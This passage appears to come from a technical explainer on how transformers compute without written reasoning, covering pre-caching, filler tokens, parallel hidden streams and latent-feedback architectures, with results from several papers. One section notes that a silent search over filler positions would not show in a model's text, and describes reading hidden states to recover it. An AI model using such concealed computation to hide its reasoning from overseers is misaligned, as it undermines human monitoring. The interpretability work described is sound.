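The terms with i < j train each position to help later predictions. Wu and colleagues remove these terms in what they call myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but an error at a later position no longer changes how the earlier ones compute their states. Any help those states still give to later predictions must therefore come from breadcrumbs. The difference in error between the myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

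They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x(n) and a switch that is on with probability p. The correct output is

x(n), if the switch is off

sin(10·x(n−1)) + … + sin(10·x(n−10)), if the switch is on

A two-layer transformer can compute the sine of each number x(n) in layer 1 and add up the ten previous sines in layer 2. The output at a position doesn't depend on the sine of that position's own number, so layer 1 computes that sine only for later positions to use. The ordinary models learned to do this, and probes found the sine of x(n) in the state after layer 1.

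With p = 0.01, the ordinary model had an error of 0.096 and the myopic model had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model computed the sines even though, at this setting, about 90% of them are never used because the switch stays off for all ten of the following positions.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens:

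| Training | Error on new text |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the error by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit. In another test, a model that only had to predict the next token, and received its past states from the ordinary model, had an error of 3.26. Helping later tokens therefore seems to raise the ordinary model's error at the current token by only about 0.02.

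Wu and colleagues also tested models from the Pythia family with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap widened with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the larger models. But these models had only a short period of myopic training after ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may come from adapting to a new training rule. The largest model is also only about a tenth the size of Gemma-3-27B.

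Wu and colleagues didn't test rhymes, but the plan in Gemma-3-27B looks more like pre-caching than breadcrumbs. The rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. On general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies alone. On couplets, probes at the line break did far better, and they also did much better than probes at the words after the break. The model seems to prepare this information where the form of the text requires it, but measuring how much of it depends on the later rhyme would require a myopic model trained on verse.

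Pretraining may also do little to teach models to prepare the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers doesn't correct wrong words this way, so it may encourage more backward planning.

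### Choosing between candidates is not yet a search

At the line break, Haiku had two candidate rhymes active at once, and it selected one of them to end the line. An iterative search would instead test a candidate, use the result to decide what to try next, and repeat. Each round would depend on the result of the one before, so the number of layers would limit how many rounds could fit in a single forward pass.

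The rabbit experiment shows several dependent steps, in which the sound leads to the candidate "rabbit", the candidate to a comparison, and the comparison to "like". Haiku therefore works backwards from an intended ending instead of choosing each word only from the words just before it. But none of the traced steps sends the model back to choose a different ending.

Suppressing "rabbit" doesn't show such a return either. "Habit" replaced it, but "habit" was already active at the line break. The researchers also removed "rabbit" themselves, so the model didn't have to find a fault in it.

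If the model searched for a rhyme by trying one word after another, a word that rhymes but doesn't suit the topic might become active in one layer and fade a few layers later, followed by a previously inactive candidate. Blocking the test that rejected the first word should then prevent the second from appearing. Couplets with harder constraints should also take more layers, because the model would have to try more words.

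*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) examined how candidate rhyming words change from layer to layer in two small models. In Gemma 2 2B, they appeared at layer 14 and remained until the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, they appeared in layers 11 to 14 and then faded. Jacopin describes both models as searching, but says that only Gemma commits to a result and that no later layer corrects this commitment, even when it is wrong. Candidates that appear in the middle layers fit selection as well as they fit search, and an uncorrected mistake is evidence against the model repeatedly revising its choice.

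Jacopin's result is weaker evidence about planning than the couplet in Haiku, because the prompts already contained the last line except for its final word. Injecting a feature for "around" at the last prompt token raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but "around" was the next word the model had to write. In later experiments, the same intervention at the line break had no effect.

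The experiments don't rule out a hidden search. Gemma's plan forms at about layer 30, so the model could do some rounds of revision in earlier layers. The method of Lindsey and colleagues also takes the attention patterns as given, so it could miss a step that works by changing where a head attends.

Rhyming may also be too easy to require a search, since a model can consider several familiar words in parallel. Reasoning problems offer more scope for search. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for information about later steps in the hidden states of models writing a chain of thought. If the models had worked out a precise plan before they began, the probes should have been able to detect it early. The probes detected precise planning only a short way ahead. A probe can miss a plan stored in an unfamiliar form, but this result does not support the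 idea that models complete a long search before they start writing.

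## Filler tokens that add positions but no meaning

Greenblatt's two-hop and three-hop scores rose when a count from 1 to 300 separated the question from the answer. Researchers call the tokens in such a count filler tokens because they add positions but no information about the problem. The simplest filler is a row of dots.

### What a row of dots adds

Suppose a model reads a question, then 100 dots, then a cue to answer. Without the dots, only the last few positions can attend to the whole question, because the mask hides later words from earlier positions. The dots add 100 positions that can attend to all of it. Each has its own hidden state, so the model can use different dots to look up different facts or try different combinations at the same time. The answer position can then collect the results through attention.

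With filler dots, the longest path is still 48 steps. Each dot is the same in every case, so it carries zero bits of information and can't bring a result back to layer 1 as the words of a written chain of thought can.

### Three numbers that sum to zero

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested fillers on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, such as 15, 75, 22 and 13. The model has to decide whether any three of them sum to a multiple of 10 in every digit place. In this list, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

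A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples. A layer of attention compares items in pairs, so a shallow network struggles to check that many triples directly. With dots, it can divide the work:

1. Each dot attends to two of the strings and adds them.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks through all the strings for a third that completes its sum.
3. The answer position attends to all the dots and outputs "True" if any of them found a match.

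No dot needs another dot's result, so a longer list takes more dots but no more layers.

Pfau and colleagues trained small models with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. When the input had six strings of three digits, the models could learn the task with or without dots. When it had 12 strings, models with dots got 100% right. Models that had to answer immediately got 66%, close to guessing, although they trained for five times as many steps.

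To check that the dots held useful results, the researchers froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer with only some of the dots visible to it. Accuracy rose with the number of visible dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version of the task, which a model can solve without fillers, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

The models needed special training to use the dots. In half of the training examples, a written list of the pair sums replaced the dots, which taught the models a method they could run in parallel. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%. Pfau and colleagues also tried training on chains of thought in which some steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as steps in human reasoning usually do. In eight of nine runs, this training did not help the models use the dots.

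### A thousand triples and a thousand links

Suppose a position in the 48-layer model needs four layers to check one triple and can check only one at a time. The answer position needs one more layer to collect the results. The table compares checking 1,000 independent triples with following a chain of 1,000 links, where each link takes one layer and depends on the result of the previous link.

| Dots | Triples per dot | Layers needed for all 1,000 triples | Links followed in 48 layers |
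| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 20 | 81, more than the model has | 48 |
| 100 | 10 | 41 | 48 |
| 250 | 4 | 17 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 48 |

Every dot can start following the chain, but they all reach link 48 in the top layer and can go no further. At 48 links per forward pass, the model needs 21 passes to follow all 1,000 links and has to write down its current place 20 times.

A transformer can follow some chains without using a separate layer for each link. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that a masked transformer can follow a chain of k look-ups within its prompt using ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or 11 layers for 1,000 look-ups. The positions join neighbouring links into longer and longer jumps. This requires all the links to be in the prompt from the start, so it doesn't work when the model has to calculate each link from the one before.

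Dots can make up for missing intermediate results when the state has few possible values. Suppose the chain applies the same rule 1,000 times to a number below 1,000. A row of 1,000 dots could compute the next number for every possible starting number, and further rows could combine these steps into jumps of two, four, eight and so on. About ten rounds of doubling would cover the chain, so extra positions can replace depth here. The number of dots needed grows very quickly with the size of the state. The best-first search described earlier has a state of 800 bits, so a table of its possible states would need 2⁸⁰⁰ dots.

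Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, show that idealized transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of fillers solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that already bounds a transformer without written tokens. In their construction, nᵏ fillers represent every way of assigning k variables to the n positions of the input, such as every choice of three strings in 3SUM. Going beyond TC⁰ requires more depth, which they add by running a block of layers repeatedly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these results depend little on the type of attention or the width of the model, and more on numerical precision. If precision stays constant as the input grows, the class shrinks to AC⁰, which has no gates for taking a majority vote.

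Fillers can also undo the effect of the attention mask. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a masked transformer can imitate an unmasked one with the same number of layers, ℓ, if it gets ℓ·n fillers for an input of n tokens. The fillers form ℓ copies of the input, and each copy reads all of the copy before it, one layer down. A masked transformer has trouble with the table look-ups of Chen and colleagues partly because the query comes last. In principle, enough fillers after the query would remove that obstacle.

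### From no benefit to a clear one

The first tests on large language models found no gain from fillers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham et al. (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant with strings of "..." on eight multiple-choice tests. Accuracy didn't increase, and on some tests it fell slightly. But even real written reasoning added more than five percentage points on only one of the tests, so fillers had little room to help. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Kshitij Sachan also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

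In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that some newer models do benefit from filler tokens. According to Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) in *Reading Between the Dots*, his tests showed gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, none of which had been trained specifically on fillers. The tests included mathematics problems and multi-hop questions, and repeating the problem also helped.

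Two papers from July 2026 extended these tests. Brauer and colleagues studied open models, which let them examine the hidden states. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models, using a count from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows some of its results, all obtained without written reasoning.

| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Source |
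| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding a number to a recalled fact | 54% | 72% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Five to seven nested operations | 45.8% | 57.0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
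| DeepSeek V3.2 | Five to seven nested operations | 34.5% | 32.7% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested operations, but this figure is less reliable. Its API doesn't let researchers insert fillers into the model's answer, so the model had to write them itself, and the responses that qualified may not be representative. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% without fillers, so it had almost no room to improve.

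It isn't clear why some models learned this and others didn't. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Brauer and colleagues found only a small gain on one task for a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for right answers. It developed strong preferences for certain fillers, such as the names of colours and fruits, but fillers gave it no lasting advantage.

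### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues read the hidden states with a logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the state after an earlier layer to see which tokens that state favours. They asked DeepSeek V3 for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. One number appeared at the first few filler dots and the other at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not.

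On sums with one recalled fact and 100 dots, copying the dots' keys and values from one question's run into another's raised the first question's answer from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore affect the result, though the model doesn't rely on them alone.

The systems of equations are the best test of what kind of computation this is, because each step depends on the one before. Without fillers, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So the fillers seem to spread an ordinary forward pass over more positions, as the L-step bound would suggest. The comparison is visual and covers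 only one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that it proves there are two different algorithms.

Fillers nearly doubled the score on this task even though its steps depend on one another. The chains have only about four steps, which fit easily into DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers. Depth wasn't limiting the model, so extra positions could still make each step more reliable.

Some of the gain may not come from computation at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the fillers in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question, and the benefit remained on multiplication without worked examples. Those positions can't have computed anything about the problem, so the fillers must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the answer position distributes its attention. Fillers can also hurt performance, as when lists of animals or colours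 lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

### Repeating the question

A second copy of the question has one advantage over dots as filler, because each word appears again at a position that can attend to the whole question.

Pfau and colleagues gave a small model a list of scrambled numbers, followed by a key for unscrambling them, and had it count the pairs that sum to zero. Computation at the number positions can't use the key because the key comes later. When the list appeared again after the key, the model could unscramble each number at its own position, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 93.6%. Writing out the unscrambled numbers gave 95.1%.

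Repeating the whole prompt also helps commercial models when they answer without reasoning. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, and repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. With reasoning, it made little or no difference. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, where repeating the question added an average of 3.09 points when the model had to answer directly and 0.67 when it could respond as usual. Written reasoning already gives the model positions that can attend to the whole question, and it also adds serial depth.

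### Four streams for every token

Engineers can also build the extra positions into a model. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat AI team, turns each token into n positions, called streams, each with its own embedding for the token. With n = 4, a text of 1,000 tokens becomes a sequence of 4,000 positions, which the network processes with ordinary causal attention in one forward pass. Only the fourth stream predicts the next token, but the keys and values of the other three stay in the cache for later positions to attend to.

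Four times as many positions would normally require 16 times as much compute for attention. To avoid this, the team had most layers attend only within one stream and the rest mix the streams. Training then took 5.1 times as long per batch for a model with 80 billion parameters and 4.4 times as long for one with 617 billion. The team added the streams only for about the last 5% of the training text.

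Both models improved on all nine benchmarks the team reports for the two sizes, by an average of 2.2 points for the smaller and 1.2 for the larger. The smaller model went from 45.8% to 50.0% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. In separate tests with Qwen3-8B, the average gain grew as n rose from two to eight. The ordinary models trained on at least as much text, but with less computing. For the 80-billion-parameter model, the extra computing was roughly equal to another fifth of its whole training, and using that much more to train an ordinary model might also have improved it.

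The paper describes the streams as giving each token "*n* internal computation steps", but the streams run in parallel and exchange information only through attention. They add width but not depth, because information still has no path from deep layers back to early ones. The 617-billion-parameter model has 94 layers, and its longest path that doesn't pass through a sampled token is still 94 steps.

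In the WeChat models, the last third of the network takes its keys and values from hidden states in the first third. This link gives early layers no access to late results, and it narrows the attention channel because the top layers can't read what other positions computed in the middle of the network. Other designs feed a deep hidden state into the added positions, which does give early layers that access.

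### Searching wide instead of long

In the earlier example, a search update takes six layers, so a 48-layer model can do eight updates per pass. With fillers, it can do those eight updates on many options at once.

Suppose a 48-layer model needs six layers to work through each step of a problem, and each step has ten options. With a thousand dots, the model can work through every possible three-step sequence, one per dot, in 18 layers. It scores each result at its dot and selects the best at the answer position. A fourth step would require 10,000 dots, and a fifth 100,000. With only two options per step, 1,024 dots would be enough for every ten-step sequence, but working through ten steps would take 60 layers, 12 more than the model has.

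A silent search can therefore be very wide, but it has to be short unless the steps have a shortcut. It suits problems where the model can list the candidates in advance and check each one quickly. It helps much less when the model has to learn from one failure before choosing the next attempt. In a best-first search, the model could use the dots to explore all 50 open nodes in a single round, but it would still have only eight rounds before it had to write something down.

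There is little evidence that language models use fillers to search through candidate answers. Baherwani and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Qwen3-235B more likely to get at least one right answer in eight attempts, but hardly improved its accuracy on single attempts. They speculate that the fillers let the model explore several candidate answers within one pass, but say that they have no direct evidence for this and that more varied attempts would be enough to explain the result.

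*Hidden Decoding at Scale* reports that in the eight-stream version of Qwen3-8B, some intermediate streams predicted a different next token from the final stream up to 63% of the time, and several made less certain predictions. The team takes this to mean that the intermediate streams keep several candidate tokens and the final stream selects one. But the intermediate streams weren't trained to predict anything, so their predictions would probably look vague in any case.

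If a model did search this way, its text wouldn't reveal the search. A long row of dots would look suspicious, but Pfau and colleagues point out that almost any undemanding text before a difficult token could serve as filler. The words of an ordinary paragraph also add positions, and a model could use the spare capacity at those positions for other computation.

The hidden states are easier to inspect. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to collect tokens from the filler positions, then gave the list to another language model without the question or the answer. They tried two models for this step, and the better one's first two guesses included the hidden intermediate values in 82 to 94% of cases, depending on the task. These were cases that the original model had answered correctly, and the values were numbers or names that are easy to express as tokens. A search over a thousand partly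 explored options might not produce any such value.

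## Architectures that return deep states to early layers

Filler tokens allow more parallel computation, but information still moves between positions only from lower layers to higher ones, so the limit of L sequential steps remains. Latent feedback removes this limit by feeding a deep hidden state at one position into early layers at the next. It adds little computation during generation but makes training harder to parallelize.

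In the 48-layer example, the model had to write at least 98 tokens between the stages of a search with 20 updates and an 800-bit state. With feedback from the top layer to the bottom, position 100 could do the first eight updates, position 101 the next eight and position 102 the last four, while the model wrote three ordinary words. This assumes that the returned vector can hold the whole state and that the network has learned to use it.

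### A memory that every layer can read

The Feedback Transformer, which Fan and colleagues built in 2020, gives every layer access to all the layers of earlier positions. When the network has finished position t, it merges that position's hidden states into one memory vector:

m(t) = a(0)·h(t, 0) + a(1)·h(t, 1) + … + a(L)·h(t, L)

Training sets the weights a(l), which are positive and add up to one. At later positions, each layer attends to these memory vectors instead of the states from the layer below. Layer 1 at position 2 can therefore read a result from layer L at position 1.

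On the programs of 100 random statements, the Feedback Transformer got 99.1% right with three variables and 92.6% with five, compared with 33.7% and 37.5% for the ordinary four-layer model. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, got 82.8% with three variables but only 32.1% with five. Fan and colleagues attribute this drop to the LSTM having to store all the values in a single vector, whereas the Feedback Transformer keeps a separate memory vector for every position.

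In another test, models tracked an agent's location through 100 random actions in a small grid. The effect of each action depends on which way the agent faces and whether it stands at an edge, so the simplest method is to update the location after every action. The Feedback Transformer got 100% right and the ordinary transformer got 68%.

The Feedback Transformer has to train on one position at a time, which slows training. Fan and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed by using one set of keys and values for all layers. This shrinks the cache by a factor of L and leaves memory to train on more texts at once.

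### Several search paths in one vector

The Coconut method (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) adds feedback after pretraining. As Tirosh and colleagues describe it, for a fixed number of reasoning steps the model takes its last hidden state as input in place of the next token. It produces no readable text during those steps.

A vector can blend several options, whereas a token names only one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could help a search for graph connectivity. If the returned vector can represent many partial paths at once, each step can extend all of them by one edge. According to Tirosh and colleagues, a two-layer transformer can then find the answer in as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between any two nodes. Following a single path takes quadratically more steps. For a diameter of 20, that is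 roughly 400 steps instead of 20.

This result shows that suitable weights exist, but a trained model may not use a blended vector this way. *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners*, by Wu, Lu and colleagues, claims in its title that models follow only one line of reasoning. The paper studies Soft Thinking, a related method that feeds back a probability-weighted average of token embeddings. Soft Thinking needs no extra training, so the model receives blends after learning only from single tokens. It would be unsurprising if such a model followed one path and ignored the rest.

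Unlike Soft Thinking, Coconut trains the model on its new inputs, so a result about Soft Thinking doesn't establish how Coconut works. But Tirosh and colleagues cite Wu, Lu and colleagues as a reason to doubt that training after pretraining is enough to adapt a model to these richer inputs. Coconut also has to compute its hidden steps one after another during training, which would be far too slow for pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens.

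### How training stays parallel

Several designs from 2026 build feedback into pretraining. Most of them approximate it by running the whole text through the network more than once:

1. In pass 1, the network processes all positions in parallel, without feedback.
2. The software moves each position's top state one place to the right and combines it with the token embedding there.
3. In pass 2, the network processes all positions in parallel again, using these combined inputs.
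4. Any further pass does the same with the top states from the pass before.

In pass 2, position 10 receives a top state from position 9 that contains no feedback. In pass 3, the state from position 9 includes feedback from position 8. Each pass therefore carries feedback one position further. Xiong and colleagues show that pass k gives exactly the same result as sequential processing for the first k tokens of a document, and an approximation for later tokens. Mathematicians call this method Jacobi iteration.

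With 32 layers and 4,096 tokens, two passes run 64 layers in sequence and three run 96, while exact feedback would need 131,072. Each pass still adds computation. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, measured 0.36 seconds per training step with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three. Developers can limit the extra computation by using a single pass for most of training and adding the others near the end.

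Tirosh and colleagues avoid most of the repetition by using a teacher, a separate, already trained language model that reads the text and supplies the state each position should receive. The new model then has all its inputs in advance, as in ordinary training, and needs only one pass. Later it has to learn to work with its own states.

### The Full-bandwidth Transformer

The design that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026 feeds the top hidden state to the bottom of the next position, together with the sampled token. If e(t) is the token's embedding, the new input is

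u(t) = W_H·h(t−1, L) × σ(W_G·e(t))

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is component by component. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each component passes. Wang and colleagues chose this form because a model could learn to ignore the hidden state if the two were added. In a smaller test, however, they found no sign that addition had this effect.

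The two matrices slowed generation by 2.3% in a speed test. Attention and the cache keep their usual form, so later positions can still read old states. Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't increase the total depth of generation by much, because sampled tokens already feed back into the bottom layer. Feedback widens that path from about 17 bits to a vector of 1,536 numbers.

During generation, the feedback loop may run for hundreds of tokens, but training covers only one or two steps of it. In a test with 200 billion training tokens, a model trained with at most two passes became unstable when Wang and colleagues ran more. They kept its error flat through 30 rounds of feedback by using three passes for 3% of the training batches. With 400 billion tokens, the same schedule failed, and they needed either a fourth pass at the end of training or three passes throughout the last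 quarter. They don't know why so few passes are enough.

The table shows results for models with one billion parameters and 24 layers, after further training to follow instructions. The feedback model trained on 400 billion tokens, with three passes in the last quarter of pretraining. The coding scores count a problem as solved if one of three attempts works.

| Test | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback on the answer only | Feedback on prompt and answer | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens |
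| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

With feedback off, the model does about as well as an ordinary one trained on the same amount of text. Turning feedback on for the answer, with the same weights, raises scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points, so the model uses the returned state. Processing the prompt a second time with feedback raises scores further on three of the tests.

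Wang and colleagues report that their models match or approach ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes multiply training compute by 1.28 or 1.5, depending on the schedule, so training on less text doesn't necessarily save compute. In the online discussion of *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), one of its authors said that they had no scaling-law results and nothing very conclusive on how best to use training compute. He argued that good text is scarce, which would make more computation per token worthwhile.

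If hidden states carry intermediate results, the model might also need fewer written steps. The abstract on the same discussion page claims shorter reasoning at equal or better accuracy, but a later version limits the claim to cases where the model gets no reasoning examples written in the ordinary way. The differences in average length are small and inconsistent in direction. Before instruction training, MATH-500 solutions shrank from about 620 to 607 tokens with feedback on the answer, while HumanEval solutions grew from 132 to 138. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feedback model learns from ordinary models' worked examples to write out every step.

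### LIFT and its teacher

The Latent Information Feedback Transformer (LIFT), which Tirosh and colleagues published in September 2026, returns the probabilities for the next token instead of the hidden state. If o(i) is the list of vocabulary scores at position i, the state that goes to the next position is

s(i+1) = softmax(top-k(o(i)) ÷ τ)

The network keeps the k = 1,024 highest scores and turns them into probabilities. Dividing the scores by τ = 1.5 makes the probabilities somewhat more even. The network then averages the embeddings of the corresponding tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A small feed-forward block combines this average with the sampled token's embedding and adds the result to that embedding. The added parts make up 3% of the weights of the one-billion-parameter model.

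The teacher is the reason for choosing probabilities. Two models with the same vocabulary can exchange next-token distributions, because each number refers to the same token in both. Their hidden states have no such common meaning. In early tests, Tirosh and colleagues also found another model's hidden states harder to predict. The training loss is

loss = −log p(correct next token) + λ × D

where D measures how far the model's distribution is from the teacher's and λ is 1.5. The second term makes the model's own states resemble the teacher's, which it will have to do without later. In the last 10% of training, the teacher drops out, and one or two preliminary passes produce the states from the model itself.

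The teacher might improve the model simply by giving it better targets to imitate. Tirosh and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary transformer with the same loss but no feedback, a method called distillation. The table shows the results at one billion parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers |
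| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIFT | 107B | 18.81 | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| LIFT without states | 107B | 19.62 | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| Distillation | 107B | 19.40 | 52.0% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary, same tokens | 107B | 19.79 | 50.5% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary, same compute | 152B | 19.17 | 51.6% | 34.8% |

Distillation accounts for less than half of LIFT's improvement in perplexity, and removing the states undoes most of that improvement. But on the tests with written answers, distillation alone scores within 0.2 points of LIFT.

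The compute-matched comparison includes the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. The teacher is a model of the same size that trained on about 215 billion tokens, twice as many as LIFT, so training it took more compute than training either model in the comparison. Leaving this out is fair for a developer who already has a suitable teacher.

Tirosh and colleagues report their largest gains on tasks that need step-by-step calculation, such as adding and subtracting a row of single-digit numbers. But at one billion parameters, the distilled model did better than LIFT on this arithmetic. With three or more numbers, the models gave the exact answer only a few percent of the time. The gains reflect a somewhat higher probability for the correct answer and are weak evidence of a reliable hidden calculation.

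### Reading from the middle layers

Xiong and colleagues tested which layer's state is best to feed back by adding one layer's state to the next position's input and varying only the source layer. The best source was layer 7 in an eight-layer model and layer 8 in a ten-layer model. Using these layers lowered the loss by 0.0044 and 0.0041 nats compared with using the top layer, even though the top layer's state has had the most processing. These differences are small and come from single runs, but they exceed the researchers' 0.003-nat threshold for such comparisons.

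They suggest that the top state is too specialized. It is used to predict the next token, which the next position receives as input anyway.

Their own design, Attention Latent Feedback (ALF), dates from November 2026 and lets every sublayer choose what to read. Let x be the input that sublayer l would ordinarily receive, and v(i) the output of sublayer i at the preceding position. The new input is

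(1 − ρ) × x + ρ × (the sum of β(i) × M(i)·v(i), over all i from l to the top)

M(i) is a small learned adjustment to each output. The weights β(i) add up to one and depend on the content, as in attention. The share ρ starts at 1%, and each sublayer learns its own value. Outputs from below l are left out because ordinary attention already makes them available. ALF also adds the preceding position's top state to the token embedding.

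Xiong and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. They used one pass for the first three quarters of training and two passes for the rest.

| Model size | Weights used per token | Ordinary loss | Full-bandwidth loss | ALF loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6B | 61M | 2.0577 | 2.0447 | 2.0333 |
| 2.6B | 102M | 1.9400 | 1.9261 | 1.9170 |
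| 4.0B | 162M | 1.8456 | 1.8322 | 1.8238 |

ALF lowers the loss by 0.022 to 0.024 nats, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%. On 17 tests, it raised the largest model's average accuracy from 45.1% to 47.0%, while the Full-bandwidth design reached 46.3%. These tests scored either supplied answers or very short completions, so they don't measure how well a model with ALF writes long solutions.

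The learned weights mostly fall on a sublayer's own depth and the next three sublayers up. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a plain average of these four outputs, 89 to 94% of the gain remained, so most of the benefit doesn't require feeding outputs from the top of the network back to the bottom. Even these short links remove the L-step bound, because a sublayer can read its own output from the preceding position, as in an RNN, and transform it again at every token.

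The gains from these sources also overlap. In the smallest model, adding the top state to the token embedding lowered the loss by 0.0189, deep reads at every sublayer lowered it by 0.0224, and using both lowered it by 0.0244. Plain addition did better here than the Full-bandwidth Transformer's gate, which lowered the loss by 0.0130.

### Source, destination and cost

Two other designs from 2026 use states from the middle of the network. The Latent Recurrent Transformer makes the state from one chosen layer available to every layer at the next position. T²MLR (Transformer with Temporal Middle-Layer Recurrence) connects a later middle layer to an earlier one. The table combines details from Wang et al., Tirosh et al. and Xiong et al.

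| Design | Source | Destination | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback Transformer | A blend of all layers at each earlier position | Every layer | Training one position at a time |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | Top layer at the preceding position | Input | 1.28 to 1.5 times the training compute |
| LIFT | Next-token probabilities at the preceding position | Input | About 1.4 times the training compute, plus an existing teacher |
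| Attention Latent Feedback | Sublayers at the same depth or deeper, at the preceding position | Every sublayer, and the input | 1.25 times the training compute |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | One chosen layer at the preceding position | Every layer | An extra matrix for each layer, plus repeated training passes |
| T²MLR | One later middle layer at the preceding position | One earlier middle layer | 2.28 times the training compute with 16 passes |

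All of these designs return deep states to early layers during ordinary operation, which back-patching did by hand. But their early layers are trained to use those states, whereas back-patching gives early layers an input they were never trained on.

### Results at equal compute

At equal amounts of text, feedback usually helps. But the extra passes cost compute that a developer could spend on more text or a larger model. Tirosh and colleagues compared the options directly in small models with about 135 million parameters:

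| Design | Perplexity after about 10B tokens | Tokens at equal compute | Perplexity at equal compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 20.30 | 23.0B | 18.02 |
| LIFT | 19.42 | 16.2B | 18.04 |
| Full-bandwidth design, reimplemented | 20.40 | 17.8B | 18.58 |
| T²MLR | 19.92 | 10.0B | 19.92 |

At equal compute, the ordinary transformer matches LIFT and beats the designs that use repeated passes, even though its training had to go through the same 10 billion tokens of text more than twice. The result for the Full-bandwidth design needs some caution. Its code wasn't public, so Tirosh and colleagues wrote their own version, and they left out one of the original measures for keeping the feedback stable.

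Results are more favourable for larger models. At one billion parameters, LIFT beat the compute-matched ordinary model. The feedback model tested by Wang and colleagues used as much pretraining compute as an ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens, yet on three of four tests it beat an ordinary model trained on 1,000 billion. However, the 1,000-billion-token model was trained with batches four times as large, which may have affected its scores. An ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens would have been a closer comparison.

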